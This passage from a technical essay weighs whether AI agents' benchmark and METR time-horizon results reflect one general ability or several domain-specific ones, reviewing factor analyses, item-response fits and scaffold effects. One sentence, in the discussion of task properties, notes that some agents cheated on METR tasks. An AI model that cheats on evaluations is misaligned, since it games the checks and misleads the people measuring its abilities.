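Zhu's main estimate is that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of common variance. This estimate comes from extracting three factors, although parallel analysis supported keeping only one. The share depends heavily on how the analysis is done, rising to 90% with one row per base model, 92% with a logit transformation of the scores, and 94.5% with ranks instead of scores. All of these figures suggest a dominant factor, but none measures how much of a model's capability is general.

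Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If these medians are a fair guide, abilities in different categories correlate at about 0.68/0.79 = 0.86. A single number per model would then rank most models roughly correctly in every category. But a prediction of a model's horizon in one category from its horizon in another would still typically be off by a factor of nearly three, by the same calculation as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9.

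Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and the correlations depend on the range of models tested. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Models that far apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, which tests models on long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

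These correlations motivated the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which assumes a single ability. Like the two-parameter IRT model, it fits one capability number for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, but it uses average scores instead of single answers. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

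Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own domain. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At five points per doubling, this gap corresponds to an agent-by-domain effect of about one doubling. Because Epoch rescales each domain index to match the general index, the indices can show a model's relative strengths but not that a domain is harder for every model.

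### Signs of an agentic dimension

Agentic work is the clearest candidate for a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component captures about half the variance and has positive weights of similar size on its main benchmarks. That share is smaller than in Zhu's data, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include video and computer use.

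Parallel analysis gives only borderline support for the second component. This component gives high weights to agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of video and visual understanding and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

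The five Claude models are closely related, so the component is weaker evidence than it would be if it rested on five unrelated models. The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores may also have strengthened the component. It used a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. If a Claude model's five most similar models are mostly other Claude models, its filled-in scores will resemble theirs.

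Zhu found a similar grouping after adjusting scores for release date. When Zhu extracted three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench. Loadings can exceed 1 when factors are correlated. The other two factors mainly represented academic knowledge and difficult physics. Parallel analysis still supported only one factor, so Zhu reports this pattern as exploratory and counts the prediction of a separate economic factor as failed.

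The label "agentic" fits this factor only partly. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises wrong answers, has a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than either customer-service benchmark. The loadings are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for τ²-Bench that runs from 0.10 to 0.78.

### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one number, by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. One method used the plain average of the 11 scores. The other used three factors, estimated without the configurations whose scores it had to predict.

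With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights toward zero, the single index explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The typical error was about 9% smaller with the three factors. The gain was 0.037 squared standard deviations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and it grew with the number of factors, from 0.021 with two to 0.059 with five. The eight non-economic benchmarks had an average gain of 0.048, so the gain was not specific to economic benchmarks.

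The result reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, with three factors doing worse than the single index by 0.23 with a random forest and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods, which predicted better overall. Trees need a lot of data to learn smooth relations, and with only 96 configurations, extra inputs can easily make their predictions worse. But the advantage of three factors depends so much on the method that it is only modest evidence for several abilities.

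The single index was a plain average, which was also not the best possible index. Even if models had only one ability, a weighted average would be a better index than a plain one whenever some benchmarks measured that ability more precisely than others. Three factors let the regression adjust the weights, so part of their advantage may come from better weighting rather than from extra abilities. Zhu fitted models with two to five factors but not with just one. The closest check is a prediction from the first of the three factors alone. It explained only 11% of the variance, far less than the plain average did, so that factor was evidently a poor estimate of general ability.

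Some configurations depart from the general pattern by more than these averages suggest. The three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, the most for any economic benchmark. Yet Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than predicted, more than three times the typical error. Six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick, did much worse than predicted.

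### Four abilities instead of one

A four-axis version of the Epoch index, from September 2026, gives every model four abilities and every benchmark a positive loading on each. This version is compensatory, so strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. Its developers also tried a non-compensatory version, which did not converge, and an intermediate one, which made worse predictions.

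The index also includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single ability can explain both results, because the two kinds of test are in opposite order of difficulty for most people and for these models.

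The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and graduate-level science questions |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

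The four-axis index predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version, with an advantage of about 1,000 (uncertainty 33) on a log-probability scale. This is strong evidence against a single ability for humans and AI models together, but weaker evidence about AI models alone, because the comparison included the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy. An axis that mainly separates people from machines would improve the predictions without showing that AI models of equal overall ability differ in how well they do agentic work.

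The axes are hard to determine. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. The developers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members, but the runs still gave different axes. The results matched only after the developers also assumed that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before.

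With both assumptions, predictions of left-out scores improved by about 107 (± 18) over the four-axis version without them. Most of the gain over one axis therefore seems to come from the extra axes. But four of the ten final runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six, with the largest differences on the agentic axis. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The runs also split with three axes and the same assumptions, so the choice of four axes partly reflects which version converged.

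Assuming that each new release is better than the last also makes estimated abilities on different axes tend to rise together where data are scarce. Their correlation is then poor evidence that a general ability links them. Data are scarcest on the legacy axis, because no one has run its defining benchmarks on current frontier models. This axis may partly reflect when developers tested a model rather than its ability.

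Three analyses have found something like an agentic dimension, but they cover many of the same models and differ on what the dimension consists of. Epoch's second component contrasts agentic work with vision and mathematics, while Zhu's factor includes a knowledge test.

### Adjusting for release date and size

Part of the general factor comes from newer and larger models being better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming exercises and graduate-level science. Removing a linear trend in release date lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. If the scores were unrelated, that share would exceed 41% only one time in 20 with this many models, so release date alone can't explain the correlations.

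Kearns instead adjusted for the number of parameters, using the scores of 4,395 openly released models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems. The adjustment lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The table compares these results with Zhu's. Zhu's percentages are shares of common variance in the three-factor extraction, and the other percentages are shares of total variance.

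| Analysis | Adjusted for | First dimension before | First dimension after | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | 90% | 77% | 1 before, 1 after |
| Zhu | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% | 1 before, 1 after |
| Kearns | Number of parameters | 62% | 49% | 5 before, 6 after |

It is uncertain how much the adjustment lowers the share. In Zhu's data the share fell by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. For 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variance they share, because later models also tend to be larger.

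Differences in sample size explain much of why Kearns found five dimensions and the others found one. With Kearns's 4,395 models, random data produce eigenvalues only slightly above 1, so parallel analysis can detect weak dimensions. With Zhu's 96 configurations, the threshold is much higher, and the second eigenvalue, 0.91, fell well below it. The subtasks also differ in ways that may have little to do with broad kinds of work. Kearns's third factor, for example, mainly represents keeping track of objects and events over several steps.

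Kearns argues that the general factor mostly stands for model size, based on a factor model that includes size. In that model, two factors with 41% and 36% of common variance replaced a dominant one with 72%. But the model also uses logit-transformed scores, which produce almost the same split (41% and 37%) without size, so including size did not remove the dominant factor.

Kearns's own predictions also show that subtask scores have more in common than their dependence on model size. Kearns used the scores of the weaker 80% of models on a hidden subtask to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. Predictions based on model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for those based on factors estimated from the other subtasks.

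### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and found that the general factor first strengthened and then weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79% of the variance up to February 2023, 92% in the following year, 80% from April to September 2024 and 64% after that. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers moved from training ever larger models of a similar kind to training models that reason at length and use tools. If that is right, a single ability would describe current agents less well than it described earlier ones.

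There are too few models to establish this. The four periods have three, eight, seven and four models. With all five benchmarks, Krakauer could compare only the two middle periods, where the share fell from 92% to 77% with seven models in each. These shares imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. But with seven models and a true correlation of 0.90, 95% of samples would produce estimates between 0.46 and 0.99. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and scores near a benchmark's ceiling vary less, which can weaken correlations. Parallel analysis did not keep a second component in any period where Krakauer could apply it.

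Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative after the first component is removed, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. However, removing the component would produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five residuals must sum to almost zero, and if some are positive, others have to be negative. One ability with no trade-offs would give an average correlation of about −0.25, and the observed average is −0.24.

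The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming exercises at 0.53. The two pairs could reflect separate abilities, one for reasoning and one for carrying out procedures. The benchmarks could also be grouping by difficulty, because the first pair is much harder than the second.

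### General ability or shared trend

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant component, which it calls deep and contingent. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities that each require separate work, and scores rise together because developers do all of that work for customers who want models that can do everything. Either explanation would produce roughly the same table of scores.

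Adjusting for release date rules out only the simplest contingent explanation, that scores on different benchmarks correlate only because they all rise over time. Models released in the same month come from developers with different amounts of money, data and computing power. A developer with more of all three can work more on every ability, so scores on different benchmarks would still correlate across models after the adjustment.

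The effect of model size gives some support to the deep explanation. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models did better on all three of their factors, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.70, and developers can make a model larger without working on each ability separately. But size helps a model learn from the data its developer chose, so it may not help much in domains those data barely cover.

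Claude's profile supports the contingent explanation, though Epoch AI considers it weak evidence. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and check whether models' scores on it track their general capability.

In a small test of this kind, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests, which cover finding abstract patterns, searching for hidden tokens and adapting to changing rules. The models' average scores correlated at 0.86 with general capability, but their scores on picture-based pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The puzzles also come from a public dataset, so developers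 may have trained models on similar ones.

There is good evidence for a strong common dimension, which remains after adjusting for either date or size, but poor evidence about its cause. For time horizons, the cause matters most when someone uses progress in one domain to forecast progress in another. If the deep explanation is right, longer software horizons should bring progress in domains that no developer has targeted, but those domains could stay far behind if the contingent explanation is right.

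### From benchmark averages to agent tasks

High correlations between benchmarks don't mean that one ability explains most of what happens on individual tasks. Suppose general ability accounts for 20% of the variance in agents' results on a task, an ability specific to the domain accounts for 5%, and the remaining 75% is peculiar to the agent and the task. Results on two tasks from different domains then correlate at only 0.20. If each domain has a benchmark of 100 tasks, averaging reduces the peculiar part from 0.75 to 0.0075, and the benchmark scores correlate at

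$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.05+0.0075}=0.78$$

This is about the average correlation in Zhu's data, even though general ability explains only a fifth of the variance on each task.

Averaging can also make domain abilities easier to see. In the same example, two separate 100-task benchmarks would correlate at 0.97 if they came from the same domain and at 0.78 if they came from different domains. For single tasks, the correlations would be 0.25 and 0.20, a difference that is hard to detect with a few dozen agents. Benchmark scores are therefore useful evidence about broad domain abilities, as long as each benchmark covers only one domain. If a benchmark is half security tasks and half ordinary programming, its average shows only about half the advantage of an agent that is unusually good at security.

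Results on individual questions can help show whether one ability explains scores on a benchmark that mixes subjects, but they require many models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* tested whether questions from the same subject produce similar patterns of right and wrong answers across 29 models. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the leading components, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulations with a single ability. However, model rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than a single ability predicts. Zheng and Yang could detect clustering by subject because they had thousands of models.

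Benchmark averages also leave out how long the tasks take humans. Two agents can both score 60% on a benchmark even if one succeeds on nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones, while the other's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The scores don't show whether the agents differ in horizon, slope or both. METR's own result doesn't help, because Epoch's table includes it as one number that combines all the domains.

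The number of tasks makes the largest difference when applying these findings to METR's suite, where a single domain may have only a handful of the long tasks that matter for recent agents. In the example, reducing the tasks per domain from 100 to five would lower the correlation between domain scores from 0.78 to 0.50 without any change in the underlying abilities. Two domain horizons could therefore disagree much more than benchmark scores do, even if the underlying abilities differ no more.

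## What task-by-task results show about a single ability

A benchmark score shows how many tasks an agent completes but not which ones. METR records the outcome of every run on every task, so its data can show whether agents of similar ability succeed on the same tasks, as we would expect if a single ability explained their success, or on different ones.

### How difficulty changes with human time

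Nguyen and Fithian analyse these records for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. In the notation used here, their fullest model is

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \beta(\theta_j - b_i), \qquad b_i = f(x_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *f* is the curve that converts human time into difficulty, ξ is the shift for the task family and ε is the shift for the individual task. The analysts require that *f* never fall as tasks get longer, but otherwise estimate its shape from the data. The version of METR's formula with one slope for all agents is the special case in which *f* is a straight line and ξ and ε are zero.

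The fitted curve is close to straight apart from a flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, where agents do almost as well on half-hour tasks as on two-minute ones. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of people working on METR's tasks and found that people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in human time between such tasks may therefore be a poor measure of how hard the work is, which may partly explain the flat stretch. The kind of task also changes just before it, from SWAA's single questions to HCAST tasks that require tools and several steps.

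Relating human time to difficulty with a curve instead of a straight line improved predictions for held-out task families on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The curved and straight fits nearly coincide for the strongest AI models. The estimated abilities barely changed and, when rescaled to minutes, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The order and spacing of agents on METR's chart therefore hardly depend on the exact relation between human time and difficulty.

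Every statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian compared assumes one ability per AI model and one difficulty per task, so these results don't test whether one ability is enough. The better predictions show that a curve converts human time to difficulty better than a straight line does. The improvement would be much the same if AI models also had strengths in particular domains.

### Why repeated runs agree

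When METR runs an agent several times on the same task, the runs usually all succeed or all fail. This happened in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the agent's ability and how long the task takes humans.

Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon makes six attempts at each of many one-hour tasks. If its chance of success is 50% on every task, all six attempts will have the same result on only 3% of the tasks. If its chance is 95% on half of the tasks and 5% on the other half, all six will have the same result on 74% of the tasks, although the average success rate is still 50%.

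This pattern could arise because half of the tasks suit the agent's own strengths and half don't, or because half are easier for every agent than expected from their human time and half are harder. Such misjudged difficulty must account for some of the gap, since the 60% figure comes from a fit that uses human time as the only measure of difficulty. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the agent's runs with those of a second agent of the same ability. Both agents will succeed on the same half of the tasks if difficulty is misjudged, but often on different tasks if each has its own strengths.

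Even the strengths peculiar to one agent may not extend across a whole domain. Kwa and colleagues describe a task that requires an agent to find a fact in a folder of research papers. They made a second version with meaningless file names and a vaguer question. People took 53 minutes on the second version and 24 on the original, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% on the original to 50% on the second. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", the exact phrase from the question, found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. This habit would make o1's runs on the original task have the same result more often, but it is weak evidence of how well o1 does research in general.

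Nguyen and Fithian accept that ability and difficulty are "not a complete summary of the AI-task interaction", but their model assumes that an agent's departures from expected performance on different tasks are unrelated. If agent D, with its two-doubling advantage in security, did better than expected on ten security tasks, the model would treat the ten results as unrelated chance events.

### How far agents succeed on the same tasks

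In their 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues correlated the success rates of every pair of AI models across tasks and found an average correlation of about 0.73. Much of this correlation reflects task length, since almost all models succeed on tasks that take a few seconds and most fail on tasks that take many hours. The success rates of two models with opposite strengths in security and machine learning would therefore still correlate strongly.

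To allow for task length and agent ability, Kwa and colleagues calculated an excess success rate for each agent on each task: the actual success rate minus the predicted rate, divided by the predicted rate. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs where the fit predicts 50% has an excess of 0.5. The average correlation between agents' excess rates was 0.38, so agents tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. They conclude that factors other than length affect AI models' performance in similar ways.

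The shared pattern is compatible with a single ability, because it means only that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It also explains why errors in different agents' horizons are highly correlated, as the researchers note. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for agents relative to the time humans need, every agent's horizon goes up.

The part of the pattern that agents don't share could reflect several abilities. If each excess rate were the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the agent, and each part had the same variance for every agent, the shared part would make up 38% of the variance. The other 62% would include chance (each rate comes from about eight runs), quirks on single tasks and any agent-by-domain effects. The average correlation doesn't show how the 62% divides among these, because it would fall by about the same amount whether D's unexpected successes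 were all on security tasks or scattered across the suite.

Dividing by the predicted rate also distorts the figure. An agent that always succeeds at a task has an excess of 1 if the fit predicts a 50% success rate, but 49 if it predicts 2%. A few surprising successes on long tasks can therefore dominate the correlation for a pair of agents. A more informative analysis would use the difference between actual and predicted rates, and compare correlations within domains with those between domains.

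### Success on machine learning research

Comparing parts of the suite comes closer to showing differences by domain. The table shows average success rates from Kwa and colleagues for six AI models on HCAST, which mixes four domains, and on RE-Bench, which contains only machine learning research problems.

| AI model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
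| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 44% | 2% |

o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are only three points apart on HCAST, but o4-mini succeeds nearly seven times as often on RE-Bench. With a slope of 0.6, the gap on RE-Bench corresponds to about 3.6 doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also does worse on RE-Bench than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it is well ahead on HCAST. A single ability would put the AI models in the same order on both parts.

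However, RE-Bench had only seven tasks at the time. The difference in success between o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 1.6 tasks, and the difference between the two Claude models is half a task. Claude Opus 4.6's large gain over its predecessor also came from a few RE-Bench tasks. These tasks may therefore separate agents more sharply than others do, but there are so few that every comparison is fragile.

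The gap might also come from task length instead of domain. Every RE-Bench task takes eight hours, while most HCAST tasks are much shorter. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success falls more steeply than o4-mini's as tasks get longer, it could match o4-mini on HCAST as a whole and still fall far behind on any eight-hour task, including one in software engineering. Comparing the two models on HCAST's longest tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

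Kwa and colleagues also sorted task families by the expertise they require, and noticed that newer AI models outperform older ones on machine learning training, cybersecurity contests and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). This is weak evidence for separate abilities, because the researchers were looking for tasks on which older models did much worse, and because a single growing ability would also produce large gains on tasks that used to be just out of reach.

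Failed runs suggest how one ability could matter in several domains. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" attributes 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by o1. An agent that recovers from its mistakes will do better at programming, security and machine learning. However, half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. Some of that increase may be because o1 failed on harder tasks.

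### Task properties and residuals

If different agents do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, some property of the tasks may explain it. Kwa and colleagues rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment, limited resources or no way to check an answer. On HCAST, each additional sign was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, relative to the rate predicted from task length alone. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation in the gap between actual and predicted success rates (R² = 0.25). The researchers chose signs that they expected to trouble AI models, so the relationship may be weaker for later agents.

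Messiness seems mostly to make tasks harder for all agents by a similar amount, rather than to test a separate ability that improves more slowly. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the less messy half. Equal gains in percentage points are not quite equal gains in ability, though, because a rise from 20% to 60% adds 1.8 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 90% adds 2.2.

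In 2026 a researcher working with METR's task data ran a similar analysis on newer AI models, using a wider set of properties. GPT-5.4 explored the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and rated the task on about 25 properties. Almost all were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the task resembles common training tasks, whether the agent can check its score with little effort, and whether the work is purely software engineering. The researcher then calculated residuals and averaged them for each task over four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

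There was almost no signal. Only one property had a significant effect in the expected direction: tasks were somewhat easier for the AI models if known approaches were enough to solve them. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of work than others and attributes the null result mainly to limits of the method and the data. The ratings may be unreliable, METR's suite covers a narrow range of work, and agents that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have been able to solve honestly.

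Whatever the reason, the result is weak evidence on whether agents have several abilities, because the researcher averaged the residuals over the four AI models before looking for patterns. Suppose all four have one-hour horizons overall, but on security tasks the two Claude models have two-hour horizons and the two GPT models have 30-minute horizons. On a one-hour security task, the Claude models succeed 65% of the time and the GPT models 35%. The fit predicts 50% for each, so the residuals are +15 and −15 points and average to zero. If all four models were better at security, or all four worse, their residuals would have the same sign and the average would still show the difference.

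If one agent's advantage in a domain isn't cancelled by other agents' disadvantages, it could easily be mistaken for a shift shared by all of them. If one of the four agents were like D, with a two-doubling advantage in security, and the other three had none, the average residual on one-hour security tasks would be about 7 points. The average would be the same if security were just under half a doubling easier for every agent.

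An analyst could use the same data to look for agent-by-domain effects. For each task, the analyst would subtract the four AI models' average residual from each model's own residual, which removes the part they all share, and then average the remainders by domain for each AI model. In the example, the averages in security would be +15 points for the Claude models and −15 for the GPT models.

### One ability across several benchmarks

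Liu and colleagues' BRIDGE method estimates one ability for each AI model across a wider range of tasks. It fits the two-parameter IRT model to METR's original 170 tasks together with SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (security contests), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and GDPval (professional work). The researchers convert difficulty to human time using METR's tasks, where each unit of difficulty corresponds to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. They find that the best AI models' horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's estimate of seven.

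Recovering this trend doesn't test the assumption of a single ability, because several abilities growing at different rates could produce it. If horizons doubled every four months in software and every twelve months in other work, they would grow by 1/4 and 1/12 of a doubling a month. A fit to log horizons that weighted the two equally would average these rates to 1/6, which is a doubling time of six months, although neither domain doubled at that rate.

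The data also contain few direct comparisons between domains. The table shows how many AI models have results on both of two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Also tested on METR's tasks | Also tested on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 | – |
| Cybench | 1 | 7 |
| GDPval | 0 | 12 |
| MLE-bench | 0 | 10 |

SWE-bench Verified, which tests only programming, provides almost all of the link between METR's human times and professional work. No AI model was tested on both METR's tasks and GDPval, so the data can't show whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest AI model in the study, has results only on SWE-bench Verified, so the estimate of its single ability is really an estimate of its programming ability.

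Claude Opus 4.5 ranks ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in Liu and colleagues' fit, but Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in Epoch AI's index, which also assumes one ability. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two analyses differ because they use different benchmarks. If a single ability explained everything, the choice of benchmarks would affect the ranking only through noise. The reversal could still be noise, since the two models are close, but it could also arise because Claude is particularly strong at programming.

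Liu and colleagues checked their fit by randomly removing up to 70% of their results. The ranking of AI models stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. This check measures how stable the one-ability estimates are, but it doesn't test whether several abilities would predict better. If programming tasks dominate the full results, they will probably also dominate what remains after random removal.

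Their best evidence about domains comes from Cybench, where they compared predicted human times with how long the first person took to solve each task in the original contests. The predictions were within a factor of two for 92% of the tasks, although the correlation was moderate (R² = 0.45) and the researchers left out tasks that no AI model solved. Security tasks therefore don't seem much harder or easier for AI models than programming tasks with the same measured time. This supports using the same conversion from human time to difficulty in both domains, with the important limitation that the first person to solve a contest task is usually faster than the professionals METR times. The comparison doesn't show whether some AI models are better at security than their programming ability predicts.

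The difference in slopes between benchmarks could also reflect a second ability. The average slope was 3.92 for METR's tasks but only 1.10 for GDPval, so success on GDPval depends much less on the ability that the benchmarks share. GDPval may mostly measure a different ability, which a one-ability fit would treat as noise. Unreliable scoring could also explain the low slope, since the researchers had a language model judge the GDPval work without seeing an expert's answer. Adding a second ability to the fit would help to separate these explanations, unless the judge's errors were also consistent across tasks.

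### Separating the model from the scaffold

An agent's single ability combines the contributions of its AI model and its scaffold. If a scaffold helps some AI models more than others, adding one number for the model and one for the scaffold will not describe their combination well.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a simple sum, in which an agent's ability is the ability of its AI model plus the ability of its scaffold:

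$$\operatorname{logit} p_{msi} = \theta_m + \theta_s - b_i$$

Here *m* is the AI model, *s* the scaffold and *i* the task. They tested the formula on pairs of AI model and scaffold that were missing from the training data, though each model and each scaffold appeared there in other pairs. Given one success and one failure, the formula assigned the success a higher probability 93% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predicting each task's average success rate for every agent scored 85% and 84%. An ordinary one-ability fit that had already seen the results scored 95% and 94%, so the sum loses little accuracy by leaving out how well a particular AI model and scaffold work together.

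This agrees with Bulut's estimate that such combinations account for only 5% of the variance in ability. The AI model also matters more than the scaffold, with fitted values ranging from −5.0 to 3.7 for AI models and from −3.0 to 1.5 for scaffolds. However, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, so many of the scaffold values are unreliable.

The accuracy measure is not very sensitive to how abilities combine. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities gave 93.9% accuracy, and using only the larger or only the smaller gave 93.7%, even though a good scaffold can make up for a weak AI model under only some of these rules. The measure mostly depends on telling easy tasks from hard ones and strong agents from weak ones, and an agent-by-domain effect of about a doubling could also leave it almost unchanged.

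Ge and colleagues use only coding benchmarks, and their formula gives each scaffold the same effect on every task. Their results therefore support adding a model effect and a scaffold effect within coding, but they don't rule out that a scaffold with good security tools helps more on security tasks than on others. They also warn that the two effects may stop being independent as developers train AI models together with specialised scaffolds. Such agents could have strengths that neither the AI model nor the scaffold would show in other combinations.

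### Comparing one and several abilities directly

The direct test would be to fit METR's runs twice, once with one ability per agent and once with agent-by-domain effects added, and compare the predictions for held-out task families. None of the analyses of METR's runs described here does this. Nguyen and Fithian's model would be a good starting point because it already allows for misjudged difficulty, related tasks and repeated runs. An analyst would need to label the domains and add the effect *u* from the earlier formula.

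Accounting for agent-by-domain effects would improve the predictions only slightly, even if the effects are real. On tasks where an agent's chance of success is about one half, a model that ignores them has a log loss of 0.693. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, as in the earlier calculation, knowing them exactly would lower the log loss to about 0.671.

An analyst would have to estimate the effects from few tasks. With a standard error of one doubling, partial pooling would recover only about a third of the gain, for a log loss of about 0.686. The gain would be even smaller on tasks where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Finding that the two fits predict equally well would therefore be weak evidence for a single ability. If the fit with several abilities predicted clearly better, that would mean agents' strengths differ by domain much more than this.

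## Time horizons measured separately in each domain

METR's suite has too few tasks in each domain to estimate a reliable horizon for each one, so researchers have measured horizons on other sets of tasks, each covering one kind of work. A single ability could still produce different horizon lengths or doubling times across domains, but it could not give two agents equal horizons in one domain and clearly unequal horizons in another.

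### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR published the first broad comparison, using nine existing benchmarks. It took agents' scores mostly from public leaderboards, which often give only one percentage per agent. One percentage can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so in those cases METR set the slope to 0.6, the average on its own suite. It then found the ability θ at which the predicted average score equals the agent's actual score *s*:

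$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-0.6(\theta_j - x_i)}}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer, such as 1/4 for a question with four options. When a leaderboard had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR estimated the slope too.

The assumed slope matters little if an agent scores near 50%, but a lot if it scores much higher or lower. Suppose an agent scores 90% on a benchmark of ten-minute tasks that can't be passed by guessing. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about two hours, a slope of 1.2 gives 36 minutes, and a slope of 0.3 gives 27 hours. On its own suite, METR found that the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope than 0.6, the shortcut greatly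 overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Best horizons, around early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving records | Not comparable | About 20 months |
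| Video understanding | Video-MME | Not meaningful | – |

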